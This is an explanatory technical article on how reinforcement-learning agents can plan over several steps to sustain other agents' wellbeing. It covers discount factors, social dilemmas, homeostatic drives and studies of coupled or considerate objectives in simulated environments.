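# Planning several steps ahead to sustain other agents' wellbeing

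## What changes when an action affects another agent later

Decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error) study agents that act repeatedly in a changing world. An agent is anything that selects actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Most of the theory concerns agents that pursue their own goals, but a smaller body of work concerns agents whose actions affect someone else's wellbeing, often after a delay. For example, a nurse decides how soon a patient should walk after an operation, herders on a shared pasture decide how many animals to graze this month, and a scheduling program sets a person's hours of work and rest. In each case, the action that helps most today can leave the other party worse off next week than an action that looks less generous.

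An agent whose actions affect another agent later can choose whatever does the most good at the next step, or it can plan several steps ahead. The two methods often lead to the same action, but a single decision is enough to show how they can differ.

### One decision

An agent must choose between two ways of helping a partner. Option A, such as a hot meal, gives the partner 1 unit of welfare now. Option B, such as repairing the partner's stove, gives nothing now but 0.6 units at each of the next three steps.

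A myopic agent, one that counts only the result of the next step, compares 1 with 0 and takes A. It does this even if it can perfectly forecast what B would deliver later, because it leaves that forecast out of the comparison. An agent that adds up all the results compares 1 with 1.8 and takes B.

Between these extremes, an agent can give later results less weight. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the value of a result once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a unit that arrives one step from now counts as 0.9, and a unit that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. Option B is then worth 0.6 × (γ + γ² + γ³).

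| What the agent counts | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next step only | 1 | 0 | A |
| Two steps, no discounting | 1 | 0.6 | A |
| Three steps, no discounting | 1 | 1.2 | B |
| All four steps, no discounting | 1 | 1.8 | B |
| All four steps, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | A |
| All four steps, γ = 0.7 | 1 | 0.92 | A |
| All four steps, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 1.46 | B |

The choice flips at a discount factor γ of about 0.73, where γ + γ² + γ³ equals 1/0.6. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) treats myopia as equivalent to a discount factor of 0. In this example, the decision reverses only when the agent counts a second extra step.

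However, raising γ can make an option more attractive at first and then less attractive. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a choice in which one branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn. That branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is one half and falls to 0 when γ is 0 or 1, so the agent takes it only for middling values of γ. A stimulant that lifts a tired person tomorrow and exhausts them the day after has the same pattern of rewards. An agent with moderate foresight would recommend it, but a myopic or very patient agent would not.

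Options A and B also simplify the problem by making the agent choose only once. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes an environment in which the agent can take a small reward at any step, or continue along a path that gives almost no reward until a very large one arrives after N steps. Because the small reward is available at every step, one good decision is not enough, and the agent needs a rule for all the situations it will pass through.

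### States, policies and returns

The standard model for such rules is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which describe the situation (how hungry the partner is, whether the stove works), and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function gives a number for each step. The agent chooses using a policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

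"Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that helps predict the future, so whoever writes the model has to include that information. After the agent chooses option B, for example, the state has to record that three payments are still to come. If it records only the partner's current welfare, a partner with a repaired stove and one with a broken stove have the same state, and the agent cannot distinguish them when it plans.

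The return is the quantity that a planner tries to make large. It is the sum of rewards from now on, with each one discounted for its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the state it leads to, so the agent does not have to write out every future. With γ = 0.9, option B gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with a value of 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.626, so the value of option B is 0.9 × 1.626 ≈ 1.46, as shown in the table.

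When values are written this way, an agent can be greedy without being myopic, although the two words are often used as synonyms. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that an agent can act optimally by greedily picking the action with the highest stored value, because that value already summarises future rewards. Such an agent is as far-sighted as its stored values, whereas an agent that greedily maximises only the next reward is myopic.

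### Counting steps and discounting them

The planning horizon, H, is the number of future steps whose consequences the agent counts. The myopic agent has H = 1. An agent with H = 3 counts the first two payments of option B in full and ignores the last one. A discount factor instead reduces the weight of consequences gradually the later they occur. With γ = 0.9, the last payment still counts at 73% of its full value.

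The two devices also differ in how they treat the end of an interaction. *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) distinguishes games that last exactly H steps from games that go on without limit. In a game of H steps, γ can equal 1, because a finite sum cannot grow without bound, but the best action usually depends on how much time is left. If the partner leaves town after two steps, the stove (option B) can deliver only 0.6, so the meal is the better gift; with ten steps left, the stove is better. In an endless game with γ below 1, the time left never changes, and the agent can do well with a stationary policy, one that depends on the state alone. Many practical planners fall between these cases. They plan H steps ahead, act once, and then plan H steps ahead again, so the end of the plan is always H steps away when they choose an action.

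Adding up the weights that discounting gives to successive steps lets us compare it with a fixed cutoff. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This is only a rough guide, because a result a full effective horizon away still counts for a bit over a third of its value. *POMRL* (2022) uses the term in this sense, but *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses it for an exponent in a bound on how much experience a learning program needs, and applies it mainly to problems with no discounting.

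Littman reads the discount factor γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* likewise justifies this kind of discounting by a constant chance of surviving each cycle. On that reading, a low γ expresses doubt about whether the partner will still be there to benefit. A low γ can also mean that the partner's later welfare matters less. These are very different claims about another person's life, but the calculation is the same for both. A low γ can also be a practical choice. *POMRL* separates the discount factor an agent plans with from the one an evaluator uses to judge the results, and an agent with a poor model of the world can sometimes do better by planning with a smaller factor than the evaluator's. A designer can therefore hold that a partner's welfare next year matters fully and still have practical reasons to plan over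 a month.

### When both parties act

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends the model to several agents, so the partner can now act as well as receive. The model still has a state, but every agent picks an action at each step, the joint action determines the next state, and each agent has its own reward function and return. Farina traces the idea to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. Littman brought it into reinforcement learning for the case of two players with exactly opposed goals, and noted that this restriction rules out cooperation. Questions about another agent's wellbeing need the general version, in which the agents' rewards can partly agree and partly conflict.

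The conflict that matters most is the social dilemma: each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs (the agent's comes first in each cell), it looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
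| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting whatever the partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, but if both defect, each gets 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

The payoffs have standard names: the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T = 5), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) sets the same conditions. The condition 2R > T + S ensures that two players earn more together by cooperating every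 round (6 per round here) than by taking turns exploiting each other (5).

The last condition covers two motives for defecting, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, while a related game, the Stag Hunt, has only fear. In Leibo and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, an agent facing a cooperator gets 4 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so a trustworthy forecast that the partner will cooperate is enough to solve the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent with the same forecast would defect to get 5 points.

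For larger groups, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines a social dilemma in words, as a situation where the group does better when an agent cooperates, each agent may do better for itself by defecting, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. It measures the group's result as the sum of all agents' rewards, which is one of several possible measures.

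In a payoff table, cooperation is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues argue that real dilemmas extend over time, so cooperation is a property of policies and often a matter of degree. For example, a herder's restraint has to be judged over a whole season of grazing rather than a single morning. They therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with cooperative and defecting policies whose long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities above. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) adds that selfish acts bring immediate rewards, while their effects on the group develop over a longer period. This happens in commons dilemmas, where agents deplete a shared resource, and in public goods dilemmas, where each agent is tempted to let others provide something that everyone uses.

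The long-run payoffs in this definition are discounted returns, so whether a situation counts as a dilemma can depend on γ. Herders who care only about this month, for example, may all prefer a stripped pasture to a managed one. Overgrazing still destroys the pasture, but their situation does not satisfy the inequalities for a dilemma, because none of them prefers the cooperative outcome.

### Prediction, horizon and concern

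People praise an agent as "considerate" or "thoughtful" without saying which of several abilities they mean. It helps to ask separately what the agent can predict, how far ahead it considers consequences, and whose welfare it takes into account.

A small change to the opening example shows their separate effects. Suppose that option A also pays the agent itself 0.2, and let the welfare weight w be how much the partner's welfare counts relative to the agent's own. An agent with w = 0 compares 0.2 with 0 and takes A at every horizon and discount factor, so foresight gives it no reason to help. An agent with w = 1 and a horizon of one step compares 1.2 with 0 and also takes A, even though it counts the partner's welfare as much as its own. With a longer horizon and γ = 0.9, the same agent compares 1.2 with 1.46 and takes B. If its model wrongly gives the stove repair only an even chance of working,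 the value of B drops to 0.73 and the agent goes back to A, even though w and γ haven't changed.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) remark in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* that prediction and concern are "often run together". Their agents have one component that forecasts the partner's next move, a separate number that weights the partner's outcomes, and a further setting for planning depth. In their simulations, prediction without concern did not produce cooperation. Psychologists draw a similar line between empathic concern, which is wanting somebody to do well, and cognitive empathy, which is working out what they think or feel, a skill that confidence tricksters also rely on.

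### Partners who receive and partners who respond

A partner who only receives help, such as a sedated patient, is part of the model's state. The agent's actions improve or worsen the partner's condition, but the partner doesn't act in response, so this remains a single-agent problem, though it may be hard.

When a partner responds to an agent's actions, today's action also affects the agent's later rewards by changing what the partner does. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if the partner's moves do not depend on the agent's, a selfish agent gains at least 1 point at every step by defecting, so it defects however far ahead it plans. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation and then copying the agent's previous move, three rounds of defection bring 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points and three rounds of cooperation bring 9. Foresight then gives even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate.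 Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive how large γ must be for several such mechanisms to support cooperation. In one of them, any defection degrades a shared environmental state, making cooperation less productive for everyone, so cooperating can be the better choice even when the agents know nothing about each other's past behaviour.

This selfish cooperation can look exactly like kindness until the partner can no longer respond. An agent with w = 0 that has been generous to a reciprocating neighbour has no reason to continue once the neighbour is too ill to return anything.

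If the partner responds by a fixed rule, the agent can treat it as part of the environment; Farina shows that finding the best reply to fixed policies amounts to solving a Markov decision process. A learning partner's rule changes with experience, however, and Leibo and colleagues note that such a partner looks to the agent like an environment that keeps changing. The agent's own policy helps shape the partner, so a policy that suited the partner last month may no longer suit it.

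### The order of the work

The opening example assumed its numbers, but in practice the designer has to supply them, and this determines the order of the design steps. The designer first describes the partner's wellbeing, including how it changes when nobody acts, because this description supplies the 1 and the 0.6. The next step is to set the objective by deciding whose welfare counts, with what weight, and how to combine several people's welfare into one number. The designer needs both before choosing a horizon, which depends on how slowly wellbeing changes and how far ahead the forecasts are reliable. The designer then chooses between planning with an explicit model and learning a policy from experience. Testing comes last and must track the partner's condition for longer than the agent's own horizon, since an agent with H = 3 can meet its objective perfectly and leave the partner destitute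 at step 4.

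## Describing another agent's wellbeing as a state that changes

An agent that looks after a partner needs one or more numbers to measure how the partner is doing. The choice of numbers comes before planning because it determines which histories the agent counts as good. Suppose a partner uses one meal's worth of energy a day and starts the week with exactly the energy it needs. The agent could bring one meal every day (a steady plan), or nothing for six days and nine meals on the seventh (a feast plan).

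If the agent treats wellbeing as a running total of rewards, with one point per meal, it prefers the feast plan, which scores 9 points to the steady plan's 7. An agent that treats wellbeing as a level to keep near a set point prefers the steady plan, because the feast plan leaves the partner six meals short on day six and two meals over at the end. If the partner cannot survive being more than four meals short, an agent that must keep the level within a safe range rejects the feast plan, because the partner would die on day five.

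A running total can't represent too much help, because every extra meal increases it. Neglect loses only the points for the missed meals, and extra meals later can make up for them. Even death only stops further points from being added. With one point per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the partner's whole future is worth 10 points, so an action that yields 11 points now and kills the partner scores higher than keeping the partner alive.

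When wellbeing is measured as distance from a set point, neglect adds a penalty for as long as it lasts, and too much help can be as bad as too little. The penalty doesn't have to be symmetric, though. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) counts only the shortfall, so an overfed partner in its simulations has no distress. Death still counts only as a large distance from the set point, so a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

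A safe range rules out such trades but doesn't account for differences within the range, so an agent that respects it can still keep a partner hungry for years. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes an artificial agent's condition by variables such as energy and heat, and adds a penalty for leaving their preferred ranges, so that success at a task may not compensate for internal breakdown. A weighted penalty achieves this only if it exceeds every available reward. To forbid breakdown, the designer has to make the agent discard any plan with too high a risk of it.

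How strict the limit should be depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. The theoretical paper *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by the time and energy needed to reverse a change. Mending a smashed glass jar, for example, is much harder than putting the lid back on an intact one. The extreme case is a terminal state, from which the agent cannot recover on its own, though other agents may still be able to help. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulated economy of language-model agents, an agent that runs out of energy stops working, but others can donate energy to it. The model of a partner therefore has to record which losses a helper can reverse.

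### Turning a set point into a reward

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps its internal state, such as its temperature or blood sugar, within narrow bounds. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, joined this idea to reinforcement learning by defining reward as relief from need. Let hᵢ be the current level of need i and hᵢ* its set point. The drive is then a single number for how far the whole internal state is from where it should be:

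D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises, and Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) uses n = 4 and m = 2, so the drive for a single need is the square of the deviation. A one-unit meal then lowers the drive by 7 for a partner four units short (from 16 to 9) and by 1 for a partner one unit short. For a partner who lacks nothing, the same meal raises the drive by 1.

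When a partner has several needs, a severe one reduces how much the others affect the drive. If a partner is two units short of water and otherwise well, one unit of water lowers the drive from 4 to 1. If the partner is also three units short of sleep, the same unit of water lowers it only from 9.85 to 9.06. Keramati and Gutkin consider this realistic, since hunger suppresses other appetites in animals. A helper using this formula attends to the worst need first, which is sensible unless nobody can relieve that need.

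Dulberg and colleagues trained agents to regulate four needs of their own. Halfway through training, they fixed one need at 20, far above its set point of 5. An agent that learned from the combined drive lost control of the other three needs and did not clearly recover, while an agent with a separate learner for each need kept them steady. The drive formula probably explains part of the failure. With one need stuck 15 units from its set point, bringing another from two units short to one lowers the drive by about 0.03 instead of 3. Keeping the needs separate may therefore be safer when a partner has an incurable condition.

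The reward at each step is the fall in drive, multiplied by a scaling constant β:

r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total fall in drive. Every drive between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The total therefore does not depend on what the partner went through along the way. For example, a partner's drive might start at 4 and reach 0 four steps later. With prompt care, the drive runs 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, and with neglect followed by rescue, it runs 4, 6, 8, 10, 0. With β = 1, both histories give a total of 4. With γ = 0.9, prompt care still gives 4, but neglect followed by rescue gives only 1.87, because discounting reduces the late relief more than the early increases in drive.

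Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. For any path that ends at the set point, the discounted total of rewards equals D₀ minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the drives along the way. When γ is below 1, an agent that maximises this reward therefore minimises the partner's discounted deviations. They conclude that an agent must discount future rewards to keep its internal state stable. That conclusion depends on rewarding changes in drive. A designer who wants the partner's later days to count in full can instead give the agent a penalty equal to the drive at every step. The penalties must continue after the partner dies, because otherwise an early death would reduce the total penalty.

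The agent will again help too much if it also earns a reward unrelated to need. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus T for each portion of very tasty food. If drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion has size K, the agent behaves as if the set point were T/(2K) higher. By the same algebra, a helper that earns a fixed reward per visit would keep its partner permanently oversupplied.

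A drive also gives an agent reason to act before any need appears, if the agent looks far enough ahead. In another of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a cue comes an hour before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The simulated animals learned to warm themselves when the cue came, because their reward covered the following 24 hours. An agent whose reward covered only the next step would treat the warming as a move away from the set point.

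Aiming for a set point usually keeps the state away from dangerous extremes, but it does not guarantee safety. Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 learning agents 30 units from the set point, and the largest deviation any agent reached was 61 units. If a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died while learning.

Applying the method to a real partner is harder, because someone has to supply the drive function. Keramati and Gutkin assume a fixed set point and leave out rewards with no known regulatory system, such as company or novelty, which matter a lot to human wellbeing. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) lists how to observe the drive function as an open problem even for salt appetite, a far simpler need.

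### Yoshida and Man's experiments

These theories describe agents that regulate themselves. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave such an agent a partner and studied what would make it help. They compared four conditions, which separate observing the partner's need from being affected by it:

| Condition | Agent observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the agent's own |
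|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the affective and full conditions, the agent's drive is D = D_self + 0.5·D_partner, which is homeostatic coupling with a welfare weight w of 0.5. The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a network with some memory of earlier steps.

The simplest environment is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. An active agent, the Possessor, has food, and a passive Partner does not. Each has an energy state of High or Low. High turns to Low with probability 0.1 at each step, and Low lasts until the agent eats. At every step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own state High, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's state High. The episode ends when either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000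 steps. The drive is about 0.05 for High and 3.0 for Low.

In the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, the Possessor rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short. An unfed Partner that starts at High lasts about 20 steps on average. In the "affective" and "full" conditions, the Possessor sustained both agents through long episodes.

The second environment is a row of five positions, with the Partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The Possessor can move left or right, pick up food, eat it or pass it. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0, and the drive is its square. Each agent loses 0.003 per step and gains 0.1 from a portion of food. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so overfeeding can end it too. A portion helps a Partner whose energy is −0.3 by lowering its drive from 0.09 to 0.04, but it raises the drive of any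 Partner whose energy is above −0.05.

In the third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and either can feed the other. Each agent loses 0.001 energy per step. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. While both can move, each has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and immobilises it. The other then has about 300 steps to bring food. A portion restores 0.1 energy, although *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives 0.3.

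The results in both larger environments matched those of food sharing. The Possessor in the grid and both agents in the field learned to help only when coupled. Yoshida and Man show an example from the field in which a coupled agent collects food and carries it to its immobile partner, which then starts moving again.

### Why observation alone did not produce help

In the cognitive condition, the agent observes the Partner's energy, but that energy is not part of its reward. Learning changes the agent's behaviour only in ways that raise its reward. In the food-sharing environment, eating is the Possessor's best action for its own energy whatever state the Partner is in, so the Possessor has no use for information about the Partner.

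The reward gives a selfish Possessor no reason to prevent the Partner's death, even though that death ends the episode. Drives are never negative, so the discounted total reward cannot exceed β times the starting drive, however long the episode lasts. An agent already at its set point therefore earns nothing by surviving longer.

In the two-dimensional field, an agent has a better selfish reason to save its partner, because it might need its partner to rescue it later. But each agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, so any rescue in return probably came too late to affect learning.

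Sanyal obtained the same contrast with a hand-built planner instead of a learning agent, in a setup where the partner's death did not end the helper's episode. In a corridor task, the coupled agent fetched food, carried it past a hazard and handed it over at step 9. The partner's final energy rose from 0.02 to 0.27, while the helper's fell from 0.745 to 0.605. When Sanyal removed the coupling or gave the agent a false reading of the partner's energy, it stopped helping. Sanyal acknowledges that without coupling, the partner's state cannot affect this planner's choices, so the negative result follows from the design. That result does not show that observation is useless to an agent whose own outcomes depend on its partner.

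Coupling did not always lead to a rescue either. When Sanyal made the corridor take more energy to cross, the agent failed to save its partner within the 18 available steps at any welfare weight up to 1.

### Why coupling without observation led to oversupply

An affective Possessor is affected by the Partner's need but cannot observe it, so it has to guess when to feed the Partner. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing runs, the affective Possessor passed food often, and the Partner was rarely Low. The full Possessor passed food more selectively, when the Partner was Low. In the grid, the affective Possessor fed its Partner at many different energy levels, and the Partner's drive varied widely.

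The published numbers for food sharing show why guessing the Partner's state is wasteful. A High Possessor that passes food has a 0.1 chance of becoming Low. If it can see that the Partner is Low, passing is worth that risk at any welfare weight above 0.1. If it cannot see the Partner's state, has w = 0.5 and looks only one step ahead, it does best to pass when the chance that the Partner is Low exceeds about 11%. That chance is 10% one step after the Partner was last known to be High, and 19% after two. Under this rule, the Possessor passes food every third step, and about four in five of those portions go to a Partner who is still High. The wasted food does not harm the Partner in this environment, but it could if the set point were two-sided or if the Possessor were passing a drug instead.

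The same calculation shows that food sharing does not test foresight, because a coupled agent with a horizon of one step would share. The grid requires more foresight, since the Possessor has to carry food across several positions before the Partner's drive falls. However, Yoshida and Man used γ = 0.99 in all three environments, so their results show how coupling affects far-sighted agents, but not whether short-sighted ones would have failed. Dulberg and colleagues did compare discount factors, for agents that looked after only themselves, and found that performance was best at 0.5, an effective horizon of two steps.

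### Inferring a state that the agent cannot observe

In the experiments so far, the simulation supplied the Partner's true energy, either as an observation or through the coupling. Outside a simulation, a helper can usually observe only outward signs, such as a face or a tone of voice. Yoshida and Man therefore ran further experiments in which a small neural network with random, fixed weights converts each agent's energy into a visible expression, a list of five numbers. Both agents have the same network.

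The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, the self-decoder, to recover its energy from its expression by minimising the squared error. It never has access to the Partner's true state, so it applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and treats the output as the Partner's energy. It then calculates a drive from this estimate and adds half of that drive to its own.

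In the grid, Yoshida and Man compared trained decoders with untrained ones, whose weights were still random. They also varied whether the Possessor observed the Partner's raw expression or the decoded energy. The table gives average episode lengths in steps over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
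| Cognitive, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An unfed Partner that starts at the set point runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so the cognitive episodes lasted roughly as long as if the Possessor had done nothing. With coupling and a trained decoder, episodes lasted six to eight times as long. Training clearly helped in the full condition, but its benefit in the affective condition is uncertain because the intervals overlap so much.

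The untrained decoders did surprisingly well. Yoshida and Man did not see this in the food-sharing environment and suggest that it may come from the continuous energy levels in the grid. A random network's output still changes smoothly as the Partner's energy changes, so feeding the Partner may sometimes lower the estimated drive even though the estimate is wrong. If so, long episodes are weak evidence that an agent has estimated its partner's state correctly.

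The method's main weakness is its assumption that the two agents are built alike. Yoshida and Man gave both the same expression network, reasoning that animals of one species show their feelings in similar ways, and they did not test a Partner with a different one. A nurse who judges pain by how she would look in pain will misread a stoical patient, and a robot has no hunger of its own to teach it what a hungry person looks like. The training error does not reveal such misreadings, because it measures only how well the decoder recovers the agent's own state. A Possessor that has always eaten well may also have few examples of extreme hunger to learn from, although the Partner most needs an accurate reading when it is extremely hungry. To find these errors, the designer needs an independent measurement of the partner, such as a blood test or the partner's own answer to a question.

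## Putting other agents' future welfare into the objective

An agent that only observes its partner's need, like Yoshida and Man's cognitive Possessor, has no reason to relieve it, so the designer has to include the partner's welfare in the agent's objective. The best way to do this depends on how much the designer knows about the partner's goals and how many partners there are.

### Adding the partner's welfare to the agent's own

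The simplest objective adds the partner's reward at each step to the agent's own, multiplied by the welfare weight w:

r = r_self + w · r_partner

An alternative makes the two weights add up to 1:

r = (1 − λ) · r_self + λ · r_partner

The two formulas lead to the same choices when λ = w/(1 + w), or w = λ/(1 − λ). The second is then the first divided by 1 + w, and dividing every reward by the same positive number does not change which action is best. For example, w = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1/3, and w = 4 to λ = 0.8. An agent that ignores its own reward has λ = 1, which corresponds to no finite w. Homeostatic coupling is a weighted sum of this kind, with drives in place of rewards.

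Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, extend the sum to partners whose wishes are uncertain. Their agent has a list of reward functions that the partner might have, with a probability for each, and adds the probability-weighted average to its own reward. In their example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for a whole shift after finishing with it. If the others' rewards count, the agent has a reason to walk back and return the tool.

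A weighted sum is easy to plan with. The agent's total return is its own return plus w times the partner's, so any method that maximises one agent's return also works for the sum if both returns use the same discount factor.

The weight is harder to choose because the right value depends on the units. If the designer switches from counting the partner's food in meals to half-meals and keeps the same weight, the partner's welfare matters twice as much. A fixed weight also doesn't change with the partner's behavior, so a partner who adapts to the agent can exploit it.

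### Adding what the partner can achieve afterwards

Sometimes the agent has left before the partner arrives. Students who share a kitchen, for example, affect each other mainly through the state in which they leave it. In the later version of the work, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, study this case. Their agent receives its own reward r₁ at every step, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" α₁. When its task ends in a state s′, it receives an additional amount for what others can achieve from there:

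r = α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′)

The ratio α₂/α₁ plays the part of w. F is built from value functions, each of which gives the return that somebody could expect from a state. The designer supplies a set of them, with a probability P(V) for each function V. They can stand for several people or for several guesses about one person. Alamdari and colleagues compare three versions of F:

| Version | F(s′) |
|---|---|
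| Average | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case | the smallest V(s′) with a probability above 0 |
| No harm | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state |

An agent with this objective only has to plan to the end of its own task, because V already summarises the partner's later returns. But if V covers only one day of those returns, the agent will ignore damage that appears on the second day, however carefully it plans its own steps.

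In the kitchen experiments, every action cost a point, and the agent used the average version with both coefficients at 1. Alamdari and colleagues compared it with an agent that counted only its own reward, and with one based on earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues, which imagined doing the next person's task itself. The table gives the extra steps for the agent, then for the next person:

| Scenario | Own reward only | Next person imagined as itself | Next person as they are |
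|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, closing the fridge takes one extra step and saves the remaining ingredients. After the agent cooks with peanuts, a quick clean would be enough for its own needs, but the next person has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. A tall agent that imagines itself as the next user puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person takes longer to reach it. In the last scenario, the agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, so the next person can bake without waiting.

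In the middle column, the agent assumes that others are built like itself, a weakness it shares with a decoder trained on the agent's own expressions. The considerate agent in these experiments knew the next person's value function for certain, so the results show how much an accurate description helps, but not how to get one.

The choice of F can change the outcome as much as the weight does. In another experiment, six agents enter a room one at a time from different places to play with a doll. With the average version of F, the first agent leaves the doll near the majority. With the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the no-harm version, it puts the doll back where it found it, because any move would disadvantage one of the others.

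The worst-case version ignores probabilities, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right can determine what the agent does. This is reasonable if the partner might have a fatal allergy, but not if it might dislike the colour of the plates. The no-harm version compares the result with the initial state, so the agent loses reward if the partner grows hungrier without help, even though the agent did not cause this. The agent therefore has a reason to restore the partner to its starting condition, but not to improve on it.

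Giving different people separate weights can lead an agent to protect some of them. In a third experiment, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. An agent that gives the owner no weight crosses the garden, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence. A fence that stops one later trespasser saves the owner 20 points, which the agent values at 20 points with a weight of 1 and 200 with a weight of 10, so only the higher weight justifies giving up 50. The fence also forces a third agent to take the longer path.

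Giving more weight to another agent's welfare does not always increase the total reward. Alamdari and colleagues varied this weight, α₂, in a game in which two agents in turn need a key to enter a factory and build a box. With no weight on the second agent, the first left with the key, and the second could not build anything. With a small weight, the first agent returned the key, with little or no loss of reward to itself. At high weights, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent, but it lost more reward than the second agent gained, so the average reward fell. Without discounting, equal weights maximise the total, so a higher weight on the second agent cannot increase it.

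The bonus at the end can also discourage the agent from finishing. If the agent loses 1 point per step and γ is 0.9, wandering forever loses it 10 points in total, so it prefers wandering to finishing whenever the others' weighted return is below −10. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when γ is 1 and every step has a penalty, because the total penalty for wandering forever is then infinite.

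In all these experiments, the other agents follow fixed policies and act only after the first agent has finished. They cannot reward it, retaliate or learn from it. The value functions are fixed too, so the experiments don't cover people whose preferences the agent can influence.

### Keeping options open when the partner's goals are unknown

A designer who cannot guess the partner's goals can have the agent preserve the partner's options instead. The usual measure of options is empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence its future states over a given number of steps. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in that many steps. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where the one with a key has more empowerment even if it never leaves.

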